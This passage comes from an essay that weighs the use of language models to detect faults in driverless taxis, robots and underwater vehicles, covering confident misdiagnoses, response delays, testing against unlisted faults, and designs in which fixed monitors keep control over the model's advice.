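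Models also make confident mistakes. In one FailBench recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported that the apple was clearly visible in the empty bowl. In the examples that Navasardyan and colleagues read, the model they studied often mentioned a doubt but still decided that the attempt had succeeded. Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so asking for more reasoning may not help. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of a correct diagnosis. People make similar mistakes, as the Kegworth crew did when they shut down the wrong engine, so the objection doesn't show that models are worse than people.

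Even a correct answer may come too late.

| Model | Typical time to answer | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model, Sinha and colleagues | 0.03 seconds | 0.8 metres |
| Compressed vision-language model, Runwal and colleagues | 0.5 seconds | 14 metres |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning, Sinha and colleagues | 3.1 seconds | 86 metres |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, Sinha and colleagues | 18.9 seconds | 520 metres |
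| Smaller models diagnosing the underwater vehicle, Halba and colleagues | 45 to 250 seconds | 1.3 to 6.9 km |

Better hardware and smaller models will shorten some of these times. Delay rules out the method when a wheel comes off, but not when a bearing is smoking or the vehicle has already stopped.

Gross faults are also rare in the training data. There is plenty of writing about failed bearings, but probably very few recordings from a driverless taxi's sensors as a wheel comes off. Results on unfamiliar data suggest that this is a serious problem for specialised detectors. It is less of a problem for general-purpose models, which beat most of the specialised ones in FailBench. GPT-5.5 usually included the shifted weight among its top three causes without any training for the task. General knowledge can evidently make up for some missing examples, at least when the sensor data are in a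 readable form.

The most difficult objection to answer is that tests cannot include faults nobody thought of, and catching those is the whole reason for using a language model. If a monitor catches 300 realistic faults in a row, engineers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of doing so well. But that conclusion covers only faults like those in the test.

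Engineers can better test whether a system detects unlisted faults by having a separate team invent faults and keep them secret from the developers. They would need to repeat each test because a language model can give different answers to the same question. They would also need to rerun the whole set after every update, even a technical one, since Runwal and colleagues found a loss of detection after one form of quantisation.

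### Using a model as an adviser

Supporters can accept most of these objections and reply that a language model doesn't have to control the taxi. Fixed monitors would still detect the lost wheel and start slowing the taxi within a fraction of a second. The language model would look for problems that are more unusual or develop more slowly, and advise on what to do next.

This is a good reply if the model can make the vehicle more cautious but can't cancel a fixed monitor's alarm. The model might ask for a lower speed, call a remote assistant or keep a stopped taxi where it is. If it then missed a fault, the taxi would be no worse off than without the model. The design by Sinha and colleagues also lets the language model dismiss an alarm from the fast detector, so that the vehicle carries on. Dismissing an alarm is reasonable when it is about an unfamiliar object on the ground, but not when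 it comes from a monitor that has detected a missing wheel.

A fixed rule could require the underwater vehicle to abort if its elevator stays at the limit and its nose remains lower than commanded, whatever the language model's diagnosis. That should catch the dangerous decisions GPT-5.5 made during descents in the underwater trials, and the model could still decide what to do about smaller shifts.

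Caution can also cause problems. An underwater vehicle that abandons its mission beneath ice may be unable to surface, and operators may start to ignore a model that often raises false alarms. Requiring a warning to repeat for 30 seconds before the system acts would remove many brief errors and still leave time to deal with a faulty bearing, but it wouldn't help if dirt on the camera looked like smoke for the whole journey.

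The model would also have to check the vehicle regularly, as the one tested by Runwal and colleagues checks the road. If it ran only when a fixed monitor triggered it, it could miss a smoking bearing, which may not set off any monitor.

The most promising time to consult a language model is after the vehicle has stopped. Cruise's taxi moved off again far too soon for any model to respond. If a fixed rule had kept it still, a model could have analyzed the evidence for 20 seconds and might have inferred that the pedestrian was underneath. Even if the model had missed this, the rule should have kept the taxi stopped until a person had checked.
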